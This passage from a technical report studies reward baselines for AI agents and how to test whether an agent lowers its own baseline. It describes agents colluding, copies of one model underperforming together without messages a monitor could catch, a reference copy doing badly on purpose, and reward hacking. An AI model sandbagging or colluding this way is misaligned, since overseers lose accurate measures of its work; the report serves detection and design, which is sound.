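| Predicted cost without collusion | 4 | 13.1 |
| Pairs that colluded perfectly in most rounds | 56% | Under 20% |
| Average number of perfectly collusive rounds | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Welfare, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |

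The rule that is better in theory did worse in practice. One likely reason is that firms have much more to gain by colluding under it, because competing leaves them with only 144 each, compared with 353 under the averaging rule. Collusion declined in the last few rounds, when the players had little left to lose by stopping.

A larger experiment, reported in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015), gave a different result. Groups of two or three firms could chat before each round, and the firms' relative sizes varied. Prices averaged 9.71 when they left out a firm's own cost and 10.32 when they included it, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Firms colluded fully in 52.8% of cases under both rules. The difference came from the other cases, where prices averaged 7.29 without the firm's own cost and 8.61 with it. For two equal firms,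 the setting closest to the earlier experiment, leaving out the firm's own cost gave slightly higher prices, but the difference was not significant.

Both averages are much closer to the collusive price of 12 than to 1, the price predicted for competing firms under the better rule. A designer who leaves an agent's own result out of its baseline therefore still has to deal with collusion.

Dijkstra and colleagues also tried setting the price equal to the lowest cost in the group. This led to full collusion in 92% of cases and the highest average price, 11.65. The firm with the lowest cost gains nothing from cutting its cost further, because its own price falls by the same amount. A designer would create the same problem by using the best result in a group as the baseline for every agent, including the one that achieved it.

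Yardstick competition has been used in British water supply, Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses, among others. Efficiency improved or prices fell in several cases, but other uses were less successful.

Using a larger group does not reliably prevent collusion, although larger groups may find it harder to coordinate. When the price included a firm's own cost, groups of three equal firms colluded fully in 71.7% of cases and pairs in 56.2%. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) explains in theory why adding equal firms can make collusion easier under this rule. With more firms, each has less influence on its own price, so competition is harsher and firms gain more from colluding.

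Experiments with language models have studied collusion under other kinds of incentives. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) used groups of eight agents and varied the number of agents needed for collusion to succeed and the size of the payoff. The payoff played a secondary role. When six agents had to take part, collusion by the baseline model increased only at the highest payoff.

Agents can also learn to collude from their own notes, without further training. In *PROVE* (2026), the rules required evidence before an agent accepted something, but the feedback rewarded accepting without evidence. Of 100 agents using the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a private reflection that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a reflection and in 11.4% after other reflections.

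Changing the reward may not undo what the agents have learned. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion continued after the reward for it stopped, even when the experimenters told the agents that it had. Collusion also persisted in the remaining agent when the experimenters replaced its partner. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it often continued when they kept part of their memory.

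These results suggest that a designer should block private communication between compared agents and clear their memory of earlier rounds. Changing the comparison groups often and hiding individual results would also make it harder for agents to punish one that works hard.

### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model may hold back together without communicating, because they reason alike. Suppose an agent that raises its output by one unit expects each of the others to raise theirs by ρ. If the designer subtracts a fraction w of the others' mean output from the agent's reward, the marginal reward is 1 − wρ. ρ is 0 for copies that optimize separately, because they treat the others' choices as given, and 1 for copies that reason as a group, because they consider what would happen if all of them made the same choice.

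The table gives each copy's output, and the variance of its reward with the noise from the five-agent example.

| Weight on the others' mean, w | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = 0.5 | Output if ρ = 1 | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

Lowering w from 1 to 0.8 adds little noise and keeps some output even if the copies reason as a group. Lowering it to 0.5 keeps half the output but leaves much more of the common noise in the reward.

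Copies that share all their parameters can still learn as if they were separate. If the training method credits each copy only with its own reward and treats the others' results as fixed, training leads to a = 1. Comparing samples within a training step works this way. But if the method credits every copy with the group's total reward, that total is zero whatever they produce, so only the cost matters and training leads to a = 0. If the developer compares each model only with its own copies, selecting models by reward minus cost also favors the one that does least.

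Even if training treats the copies separately, a deployed model might later work out that its peers are copies of itself and will probably reach the same conclusion it does. If it values its reward, this gives it a reason to hold back, even though no copy has sent a message that a monitor could detect.

The designer can limit this by including different models in the comparison. If two of an agent's four peers are copies and the other two choose independently, an increase in output by all the copies raises each copy's baseline by only half as much. Copies that reason as a group then produce 0.5 instead of nothing, even at w = 1. Different models may still reason alike if their developers trained them on similar data, so using different models does not guarantee that ρ is zero.

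## Freezing, delaying or separately measuring the baseline

If a designer has no comparable agents, or only copies of one model that could deliberately underperform together, the designer can fix the baseline in advance, update it with results only after a delay, or measure it on runs that the agent does not control. Calculations below without a named source are original.

### Freezing the baseline

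A frozen baseline predictor keeps the same parameters for as long as the designer rewards the agent against it. In the running example, an extra unit of outcome then earns one full unit of reward at every discount factor, so the agent produces 1. Only the parameters have to stay fixed, so the predictor can still adjust for difficulty using each new task's description, and the day's server load if the agent cannot affect it.

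A frozen predictor becomes less accurate as the tasks or the agent's ability change. Suppose it expects 12 passed tests, but the agent has improved and now passes 17 on an ordinary day. Ordinary work then scores +5, and a bad day can still score +3. With a linear reward, this error does not change the agent's best output. It does matter if the agent can choose its tasks, because it will prefer the ones with the most outdated baselines, or if the designer rewards only output above the baseline. In the earlier example of such a reward, output is (2 − b)/3, so a baseline b stuck at 1.7 reduces output to 0.1.

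A stale baseline can also make policy-gradient training noisier. To avoid this, the designer can define the reward as the outcome minus the frozen prediction, and have the training algorithm subtract a second baseline, a critic's current estimate of that reward. The designer can keep retraining the critic because it reduces noise without changing the reward.

Freezing the baseline does not help if the agent can influence the data used to fit the predictor. Suppose the average outcome of ten trial periods becomes the permanent baseline. At δ = 0.9, an extra unit in the last trial period raises every later baseline by 0.1. The discounted deductions add up to 0.9, so the marginal reward in that period is only 0.1. Fitting the predictor to results from an earlier model or another system is safer.

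A frozen baseline suits projects that are short compared with the pace of change, with tasks that the designer assigns.

### Resetting the baseline at intervals

A designer can limit staleness by freezing the baseline and resetting it periodically, but this brings back the ratchet effect. If the baseline is reset every 10 periods to the average of the last 10 outcomes, an extra unit of outcome raises the baseline by 0.1 throughout the next window. At δ = 0.9, the marginal reward falls from 0.77 at the start of a window to 0.41 at its end, because the deductions are closer.

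Longer windows weaken the effect. With resets every 50 periods, the marginal reward never falls below 0.82 at the same δ, but the baseline can depend on results that are almost 100 periods old.

The designer should not set the baseline from a short stretch just before the reset. If only the last period of each window counts, an extra unit in that period raises ten baselines by a whole unit, so its marginal reward is −4.9. An agent that cannot push its outcome below zero will produce 1 in each of the first nine periods of a window and nothing in the tenth. Average output falls only to 0.9, but the baseline is about zero in every window and no longer reflects what the agent can do. Choosing the measured period at random, without telling the agent, has the same effect on its incentives as averaging over the window.

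Resets are reasonable when the agent's ability changes slowly and each window is long compared with the agent's planning horizon.

### Delaying the update

A delayed baseline still uses the agent's results, but only after a fixed lag. Each deduction then arrives later, and an agent that discounts the future gives it less weight. With a running average at α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, ten extra periods of lag raise the marginal reward from 0.18 to 0.71. The gain is much smaller for a patient agent:

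| Baseline | Marginal reward at δ = 0.9 | Marginal reward at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Running average, α = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The same, with ten extra periods of lag | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Reset every 10 periods to the average of the last 10 | 0.77 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.05 |
| Frozen | 1 | 1 |

An agent that does not discount future rewards loses the whole unit however long the lag is, unless its work ends first. If the work does end, ten extra periods of lag fully protect the last 11 periods, because results from those periods cannot reach a baseline before the work ends.

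Delay makes the baseline less accurate. If the agent's results improve by 0.02 per period, ten extra periods of lag put the baseline another 0.2 too low. Delay can also keep the baseline from settling. In the earlier example, where output falls from 1 to 0 as the baseline rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a running average with α = 0.2 settled at 0.5. With one extra period of lag, small swings around 0.5 no longer die out.

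Delay is therefore most useful when the designer knows the agent's horizon is short, for instance because training credits each action only with reward from the next few periods.

### Measuring the baseline on reference runs

The designer can also assign a random share of the tasks to a fixed reference policy and use its results as the baseline. Unlike a frozen baseline, this one tracks changes in task difficulty and in the environment. It does not depend on how well the agent performs, so the marginal reward is still 1.

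Suppose the reference policy handles 500 of 10,000 tasks and succeeds on 60% of them. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Halving this error would take 2,000 tasks. If the designer wants a separate baseline for each of ten equally common task types, each baseline rests on only 50 tasks, and the standard error rises to 6.9 points. An error in a shared baseline shifts every reward by the same amount, so it does not change which output earns the agent the most reward, but it does make the score a less accurate measure of how good the agent is.

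The main drawback is that the reference policy does some tasks worse than the agent would have. If the agent would have succeeded on 70% of those 500 tasks, the designer loses about 50 successes. When tasks can safely be run twice, as many programming tasks can, the reference policy can attempt copies of the agent's tasks instead, though this takes extra computing time.

The designer has to divide the tasks at random between the agent and the reference policy before the agent sees them. An agent that could pass tasks on would lower its own baseline by sending the hard ones to the reference policy. The reference policy also needs its own files and tools. If it uses tools that the agent maintains, the agent can lower the baseline by neglecting them.

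The reference policy does not learn, so an improving agent will beat it by a growing margin. Replacing it with a recent copy of the agent makes the baseline depend on the agent's behavior again. If the copy can recognize its reference runs and values the later agent's reward, it may also have a reason to do badly in them to lower the baseline. An older model with no stake in the result is a better choice.

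Reference runs suit a designer with many tasks whose difficulty keeps changing.

### Asking what would have happened without the agent

When several agents produce one shared result, a reference run of the whole team may be too expensive. A difference reward instead compares the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

difference reward = (team's result) − (team's result with this agent's action replaced by a default)

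The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's result. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls such a reward "factored".

 

A factored reward can still be hard to learn from. If every agent receives the team's result as its reward, for example, the reward is factored, but each agent's effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the others. Subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the other agents.

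If five agents contribute to a total and one of them shares a tool that raises every agent's output by one unit, the total and that agent's difference reward both rise by five. Under a peer comparison, the agent would gain nothing. If two agents fix the same bug, each gets a difference reward of zero for it, because the other would have fixed it anyway.

Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compares two utilities that subtract a baseline from the team's result. The wonderful life utility subtracts the result with the agent's action replaced by a fixed default. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average result over the actions the agent might have taken. In the test, each of 100 agents decided whether to include its own inaccurate device in a group whose average error should be close to zero. Agents that received only the team's result had trouble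 learning, and agents with the aristocrat utility did best. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* also reports better results with such utilities than with the most natural version of an economic method that charges agents for their effects on others.

The aristocrat utility can be a problem when used as an agent's reward. If its average is taken over the agent's current policy, a better policy raises the agent's own baseline. In the running example, the agent's expected reward is then zero at every output, as with an accurate retrained baseline. A fixed default avoids this problem.

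### Counterfactuals as a training aid

The same average is harmless when the training algorithm holds it constant. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use it this way in a method called COMA. A central critic estimates the team's return, Q, for any combination of actions. Each agent's update then uses

Q(actions taken) − average of Q over this agent's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed

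COMA's baseline is an average that is the same whichever action the agent took, so it adds zero to the expected gradient. Difference rewards usually require a simulator and a default action, but COMA needs neither. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing the difference from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment.

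The critic's errors can still bias training, because COMA also uses the critic to estimate the value of the action taken. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions that lead to team rewards of 10 and 6, but the critic predicts 8 for both. COMA's difference is then zero for each action, and the agent learns nothing. Subtracting the same prediction of 8 from the measured reward would give the correct differences of +2 and −2.

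Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) take this second approach in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, training a network to predict the team's immediate reward and using it only for the baseline. They argue that the gradient stays unbiased even when the network is wrong, but their proof treats later states as given, so it holds only if the agent's action does not affect them. Suppose an agent's first action leads either to a state where the team earns 5 whatever the agent does next, or to one where it earns 0. The difference at the second step is zero in both states, so the agent gets no credit for reaching the better one. COMA avoids this problem because its baseline uses only the state before the action.

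In experiments on two grid tasks, agents with exact difference rewards learned good policies at every team size. Agents that estimated these rewards with a learned network beat COMA, but on one of the tasks they fell short of the agents with exact rewards when teams were larger. On that task, the network's predictions were much less accurate for actions that the agents rarely took, which are often the ones needed to compute a counterfactual. Castellini and colleagues also note that training the network on the agents' own behavior can bias it toward the situations they already visit. Random errors equally likely in either direction did little harm because they tended to cancel, while setting some of the rewards to zero did more harm.

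### Keeping the luck the same

A simulation can also replay what happened with the same luck but a different action. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train models to do this and use the predicted returns as baselines. In a game where a dinosaur must avoid random obstacles, the model predicts what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped over the obstacle that actually appeared. These baselines remove the effect of luck that no ordinary baseline could predict. They cause no bias if the counterfactuals are exact, because the luck does not depend on the agent's choice.

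If the model is inexact, the bias is at most the average error in its predicted returns multiplied by the maximum length of the update direction. This bound grows as the agent's policy moves away from the one that produced the model's training data. It doubles if the agent reaches some situations up to four times as often as that policy did.

Over 15 training runs of the dinosaur game, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary simulation. Agents trained with exact counterfactuals hit 3.3%. The results with the ordinary simulation varied so widely that a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap.

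Errors in the model matter more if the designer uses the difference as the agent's reward. If the model wrongly attributes a share k of the agent's output to luck, the reward for each extra unit of output falls to 1 − k, as with any baseline that rises with the agent's current output. Retraining the model on the agent's results would also let the agent influence its later baselines. Counterfactual rewards therefore work best when the designer has an accurate simulator that does not learn from the agent.

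### Frozen references in language-model training

One way developers of language models use a frozen model is to measure another model's win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers that model's answer to the frozen model's. If the win rate is the reward, the frozen model's answers act as a baseline.

This baseline becomes less useful as the model improves. In a common model of preferences, the win rate p is a logistic function of the difference in quality between the two answers, so a small improvement in quality raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). At a win rate of 90%, the same improvement raises p only 36% as much as it does at 50%. A stronger fixed opponent restores the incentive to improve. Using the model's own latest version as the opponent also brings the win rate back to 50%, but it does so after every improvement, so an agent that plans ahead has less to gain from improving.

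The other use is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this reference as typically a snapshot of the model taken before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. For each answer, the designer subtracts

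β × log(current probability / reference probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and the model has become eight times as likely to give an answer, the penalty is 0.21, whether the answer is right or wrong. The reference does not predict the outcome, so this is a constraint on the policy and not a baseline. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, whereas classical PPO typically used the previous version of the policy.

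### What updating the reference policy does

Raising a baseline to the agent's level reduces the reward for good results, whereas moving a reference policy to the agent's current behavior increases reward by canceling the penalty the agent has built up.

The running example shows this if we remove the baseline and replace the cost a²/2 with (a − a₀)²/2, where a₀ is the reference policy's output. With a₀ fixed at 0, the agent produces 1. If the designer then sets a₀ to 1, the agent produces 2, then 3 after the next update, and so on. An agent that anticipates an update every period raises its output faster, because each increase also lowers the cost of later output. At δ = 0.9, its output rises by 10 per period instead of 1.

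Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* that if training reaches the best policy in each round and the designer then updates the reference, T rounds at strength β have the same result as one round at β/T. When answers are either right or wrong, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a model that starts with a 10% success rate reaches 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five.

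Updating therefore helps when the penalty is blocking real improvement, but it also lets the model move further toward exploiting any flaw in the reward.

### When refreshing the reference helps

The case for updating the reference is clearest in long training runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that with a fixed reference, the accumulated penalty can eventually dominate the objective and stall learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a run whose scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and others that stopped improving while the KL divergence spiked. It reset both the reference and the optimizer's internal state, so resetting the reference alone may not explain the recovery. In *ARMOR* (2026), resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak than never resetting it. Starting from a better reference also raised the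 peak.

A training method that relies heavily on the reference can improve a lot when the reference is updated. Zhang and Zhang report that their method averaged 33.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with a fixed reference and 46.6% with one updated every 160 steps. GRPO scored 42.6% with a fixed reference. Their method learns by comparing rewards after adjusting them for the reference, which may explain why it did much worse with a fixed reference that had become outdated.

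The benefit varies with the task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests resets with learned reward models, which a language model can exploit. The table gives win rates against fixed reference answers.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
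| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resetting the reference gave large gains in three of the four summary tests but little or nothing on general instructions. With the Pythia 1B model, a weaker penalty could not match the gains on summaries, even though in theory the two methods have the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeds between resets. When training continued after the reward had leveled off, the model moved to policies where small changes affected the reward less and the reward model was more accurate. A designer who resets the reference as soon as the reward stops rising may therefore lose much of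 the benefit.

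## Testing whether an agent is moving its own baseline

Freezing a baseline or measuring it separately is easiest before the agent starts work, but a reviewer may have to judge a system that already retrains its baseline on the agent's results. The reviewer can tell from the logs whether output has fallen, but usually needs an experiment to find out why. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

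### Logging outcomes in absolute terms

We cannot detect the problem from rewards alone, because an accurate baseline brings the average reward to zero at any level of output. Suppose the agent in the running example cuts its output from 1 to 0.18 while its baseline is a running average with α = 0.5. Ignoring noise, its reward is −0.82 in the first period, −0.41 in the second, and within 0.03 of zero by the sixth. If output falls by 0.01 per period, the reward stays near −0.02, and ordinary noise will hide it.

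The log should contain each raw outcome, the task, the baseline, the predictor's version, the weight of the period and the date of each update. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

Raw outcomes also fall when tasks get harder. To adjust for this, the reviewer can run a frozen copy of the first predictor on every new task and track the outcome minus the copy's prediction, without using this difference in the reward. A baseline that rises after good results is not evidence of a problem, as the survey of managers showed.

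### Dips before resets and in low-stakes periods

An agent that anticipates a baseline reset gains most from poor results just before it. If the baseline resets every 10 periods to the average of the last 10 outcomes, and δ = 0.9, the agent's output averages 0.72 in the first half of each window and 0.52 in the second. If each outcome has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a reviewer needs about 80 windows to detect this difference reliably, so the lack of a visible dip in a short log is only weak evidence that the agent isn't moving its baseline.

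A dip can also have innocent causes:

- Resets happen at the end of the month, when servers are busy or tasks are harder.
- The agent's notes and temporary files pile up and slow it down until the operator clears them at the reset.
- The operator installs a better model at the same time as the new baseline.
- The operator resets the baseline whenever results have been poor, so a dip comes before every reset even if results vary only by chance.

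*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) likewise distinguishes data changes caused by a deployed model from those with outside causes, such as an aging population in a hospital's records. Here, the reviewer can separate the two by drawing the reset dates at random and announcing them to the agent in only half of the runs. A dip that appears only before announced resets is strong evidence of anticipation.

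Low-stakes periods need a different comparison. If a practice period has a weight of only 0.2, each unit of output earns a reward of 0.2, so the agent in the running example produces 0.2 even with a frozen baseline. Low output may therefore mean only that the agent is saving its effort for work with higher rewards. The reviewer can tell the agent which practice results will feed into the baseline and which will not. If the agent does worse when the results will feed into it, the agent is probably trying to lower the baseline.

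### Randomizing the update rate

A more direct test changes how fast the baseline learns. The reviewer starts a set of independent runs, assigns each one an update rate of 0.1 or 0.5 at random, and compares the average output. At δ = 0.9, the formula for the marginal reward predicts outputs of 0.526 and 0.182, a difference of 0.344. The number of runs needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (difference)²

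where σ is the standard deviation of measured output between runs with the same update rate. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. With σ = 1, the result is 15.7/0.344², or about 130 runs per group.

Averaging over more periods reduces the noise within each run, but not lasting differences between runs, such as those caused by random starting points in training. If the noise in each period has a standard deviation of 1 and the lasting differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging 100 periods gives each run's average a variance of σ² = 0.3² + 1²/100 = 0.10. About 14 runs per group are then enough. Counting the 100 periods as 100 separate runs would be a mistake, because they share the same starting point.

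Each run needs its own baseline and memory. The reviewer should also either set the update rate before training starts or tell the agent the rate, since an agent trained at one rate may not detect a switch to another.

The table shows how the required number of runs depends on the agent's discount factor, with σ = 1.

| δ | Output, frozen baseline | Output, α = 0.1 | Output, α = 0.5 | Runs per group, 0.1 against 0.5 | Runs per group, frozen against 0.5 |
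|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No difference to detect | No difference to detect |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 268 | 142 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.182 | 133 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.020 | About 3,000 | 17 |

A very patient agent almost stops working at update rates of both 0.1 and 0.5, so comparing the two could easily miss the worst case. Comparing against a group with a frozen baseline avoids this problem and needs fewer runs. This group resembles what Fybish and Susnjak call a hold-out set, a part of the population that the model's predictions do not affect. They warn that hold-out sets raise ethical problems in medicine because some patients would go without a recommended treatment.

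If output differs between the groups, the incentive may not be the cause. A baseline that updates quickly is noisier, for example, and the noise could disrupt training. To check, the reviewer can add a group with α = 0.5 in which each baseline learns from another run's outcomes. The noise is then similar, but the agent's results no longer affect its own baseline. If output recovers, the agent was probably holding back to keep its baseline low.

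With 133 runs per group, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.24 on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of zero rules out the 0.34 predicted at δ = 0.9, but not a difference of 0.2. Even if the true difference is 0.34, one experiment in five will find no statistically significant difference. After a null result, the agent could also still start holding back later in training, behave differently when it recognizes a test, or influence its baseline by choosing its tasks.

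### Varying the baseline itself

The reviewer can also estimate the distribution map by changing the deployed baseline and recording the outcomes. This can reveal an agent that gives up when its baseline looks too high. It does not replace the test of update rates, because an agent with a linear reward may respond only to the update rule.

Existing logs are usually not enough to test whether an agent is moving its own baseline. If the predictor always gives 5 for a hard task and 18 for an easy one, the reviewer cannot tell from the logs how the agent would handle the hard task with a baseline of 7. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage in data from a single model. The reviewer can fix it by adding a random offset to each baseline. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which deliberately misclassifies some cases to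 find out whether the model caused a change in the data.

In the earlier example of an agent paid only for beating its baseline, output at baseline b is (2 − b)/3, which is 0.667 at a baseline of 0 and 0.333 at a baseline of 1. The noise in that example has a variance of 4/3, so the formula above gives a sample size of about 190 periods at each baseline. The periods can count as separate observations because this agent ignores retraining.

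### Fitting the response, then optimizing against it

Miller and colleagues use such experiments to look for the performatively optimal model. They assume that deploying parameters θ shifts every data point by μθ, where μ is unknown but fixed. Their method has two stages:

1. The designer deploys n models with random parameters, records one data point under each, and estimates μ by least squares. The designer then collects n more points with all parameters set to zero, which shows the data without any reaction.
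2. For each candidate θ, the designer adds the estimated shift to the points collected at zero and calculates the average loss. The candidate with the lowest loss wins, and the designer does not have to deploy the others.

For the agent paid only for beating its baseline, the first stage would show that output is 0.667 at b = 0 and falls by a third of a unit for each unit of baseline. The predicted squared error beyond noise is then (0.667 − 4b/3)², which is lowest at b = 0.5. Repeated retraining also leads to this stable baseline.

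The method needs much less data than a search that only measures each deployed model's loss. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, getting a model with d parameters within Δ of the lowest performative risk takes d/Δ samples with the method and d²/Δ² with the search. With 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples against 1,000,000. The result assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, noise without heavy tails, and data with about as many dimensions as the model has parameters.

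The search also needs the performative risk to be convex, or it may get stuck. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if the distribution map meets a further condition and ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. For some maps, the risk is convex however strong the reaction is, as with a constant baseline, squared error and a linear response.

They tested the method on artificial regression data and on the credit simulator described earlier, running each algorithm 50 times. When the simulated applicants reacted weakly, the two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while the search had not fully converged after a million. When they reacted very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the search never reached a useful level. But the simulated applicants react exactly as the method assumes, so this was a favorable test.

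Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish statistical error in a fitted response, which comes from having too few samples, from misspecification error, which comes from fitting the wrong kind of curve and which more data will not remove. At δ = 0.9, for example, a straight line through the outputs at α = 0.1 and 0.5 in the table above predicts an output of 0.61 with a frozen baseline, but the true value is 1. A reviewer should therefore test the update rule that the designer intends to adopt instead of extrapolating from other rules.

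### Learning from agents that have already reacted

A reviewer who tests a baseline on a pilot group may want to know how well it will work for all agents. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study this problem for predictors in general in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026). They bound a model's excess risk, which is its expected loss on the whole population minus that of the best available model.

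When only the sample reacts to predictions, the bound has three parts. The first covers chance differences between the sample and the population, and the second covers the variety of models the designer could have fitted. Both shrink as the sample grows. The third grows with the share of the sample whose data changed after the predictions, and a larger sample reduces it only if that share falls.

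The third part also depends on how often the designer retrains. It contains the product ε(1 + L), where L is the most that the best-fitting model can move when the data move by one unit. If the product is 0.5, the third part is 1.9 times as large after five updates of the sample as after one. It is 5 times as large if the product is 1, and 13 times as large if the product is 1.5.

If the population also reacts, the bound grows at a similar rate. In the worst case, the sample confirms the predictions and the population does the opposite. For example, a pilot group might work just hard enough to meet its baseline, while other agents give up when given the same one.

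Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the guarantee weakens as predictions change more of the data. Data that have already changed still help to estimate how many units will react. Suppose 2%, 3% and 7% of a sample change in three rounds. The basic bound uses the highest share, 7%, but pooling the rounds gives 4%, which makes the bound tighter. The tightest bound comes from combining this estimate with the model fitted before anyone reacted. This result supports fitting a baseline to data from before the agent faced that baseline, although a retrained model with a weaker guarantee may still predict better.

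Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Job centers can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training then changes who stays unemployed. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their recorded features within 14 days. With 95% probability, the refitted model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, and the part of the bound that covers reactions accounts for 0.29 of this. The guarantee is loose, since forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69.

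They call the exercise a "mere illustration" because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Without them, nobody can tell which of the 1,816 changes the predictions caused.

In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, assuming that everyone trained found a job. The bound rose as more people received training, so the guarantee got weaker, but this does not show that actual predictions got worse.

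### What researchers have tried on real deployments

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulations. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found that many proposed algorithms had been demonstrated only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a few studies with real data in which predictions changed only the outcomes, but performative prediction was not the main focus of those studies, and their datasets are not public.

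The test of update rates is an original proposal, and no one has tried it on a real agent. The closest precedents are the food stand experiment and the comparison of North Carolina schools.

Kehrenberg and colleagues give three reasons for the lack of distribution maps from real deployments. Researchers learn only about the models they deploy, the results apply only to one model design, and each deployment can be expensive or unethical. These obstacles are smaller for a constant baseline on software tasks, because the baseline is a single number with the same meaning in any system and a developer can run many copies of an agent in parallel.
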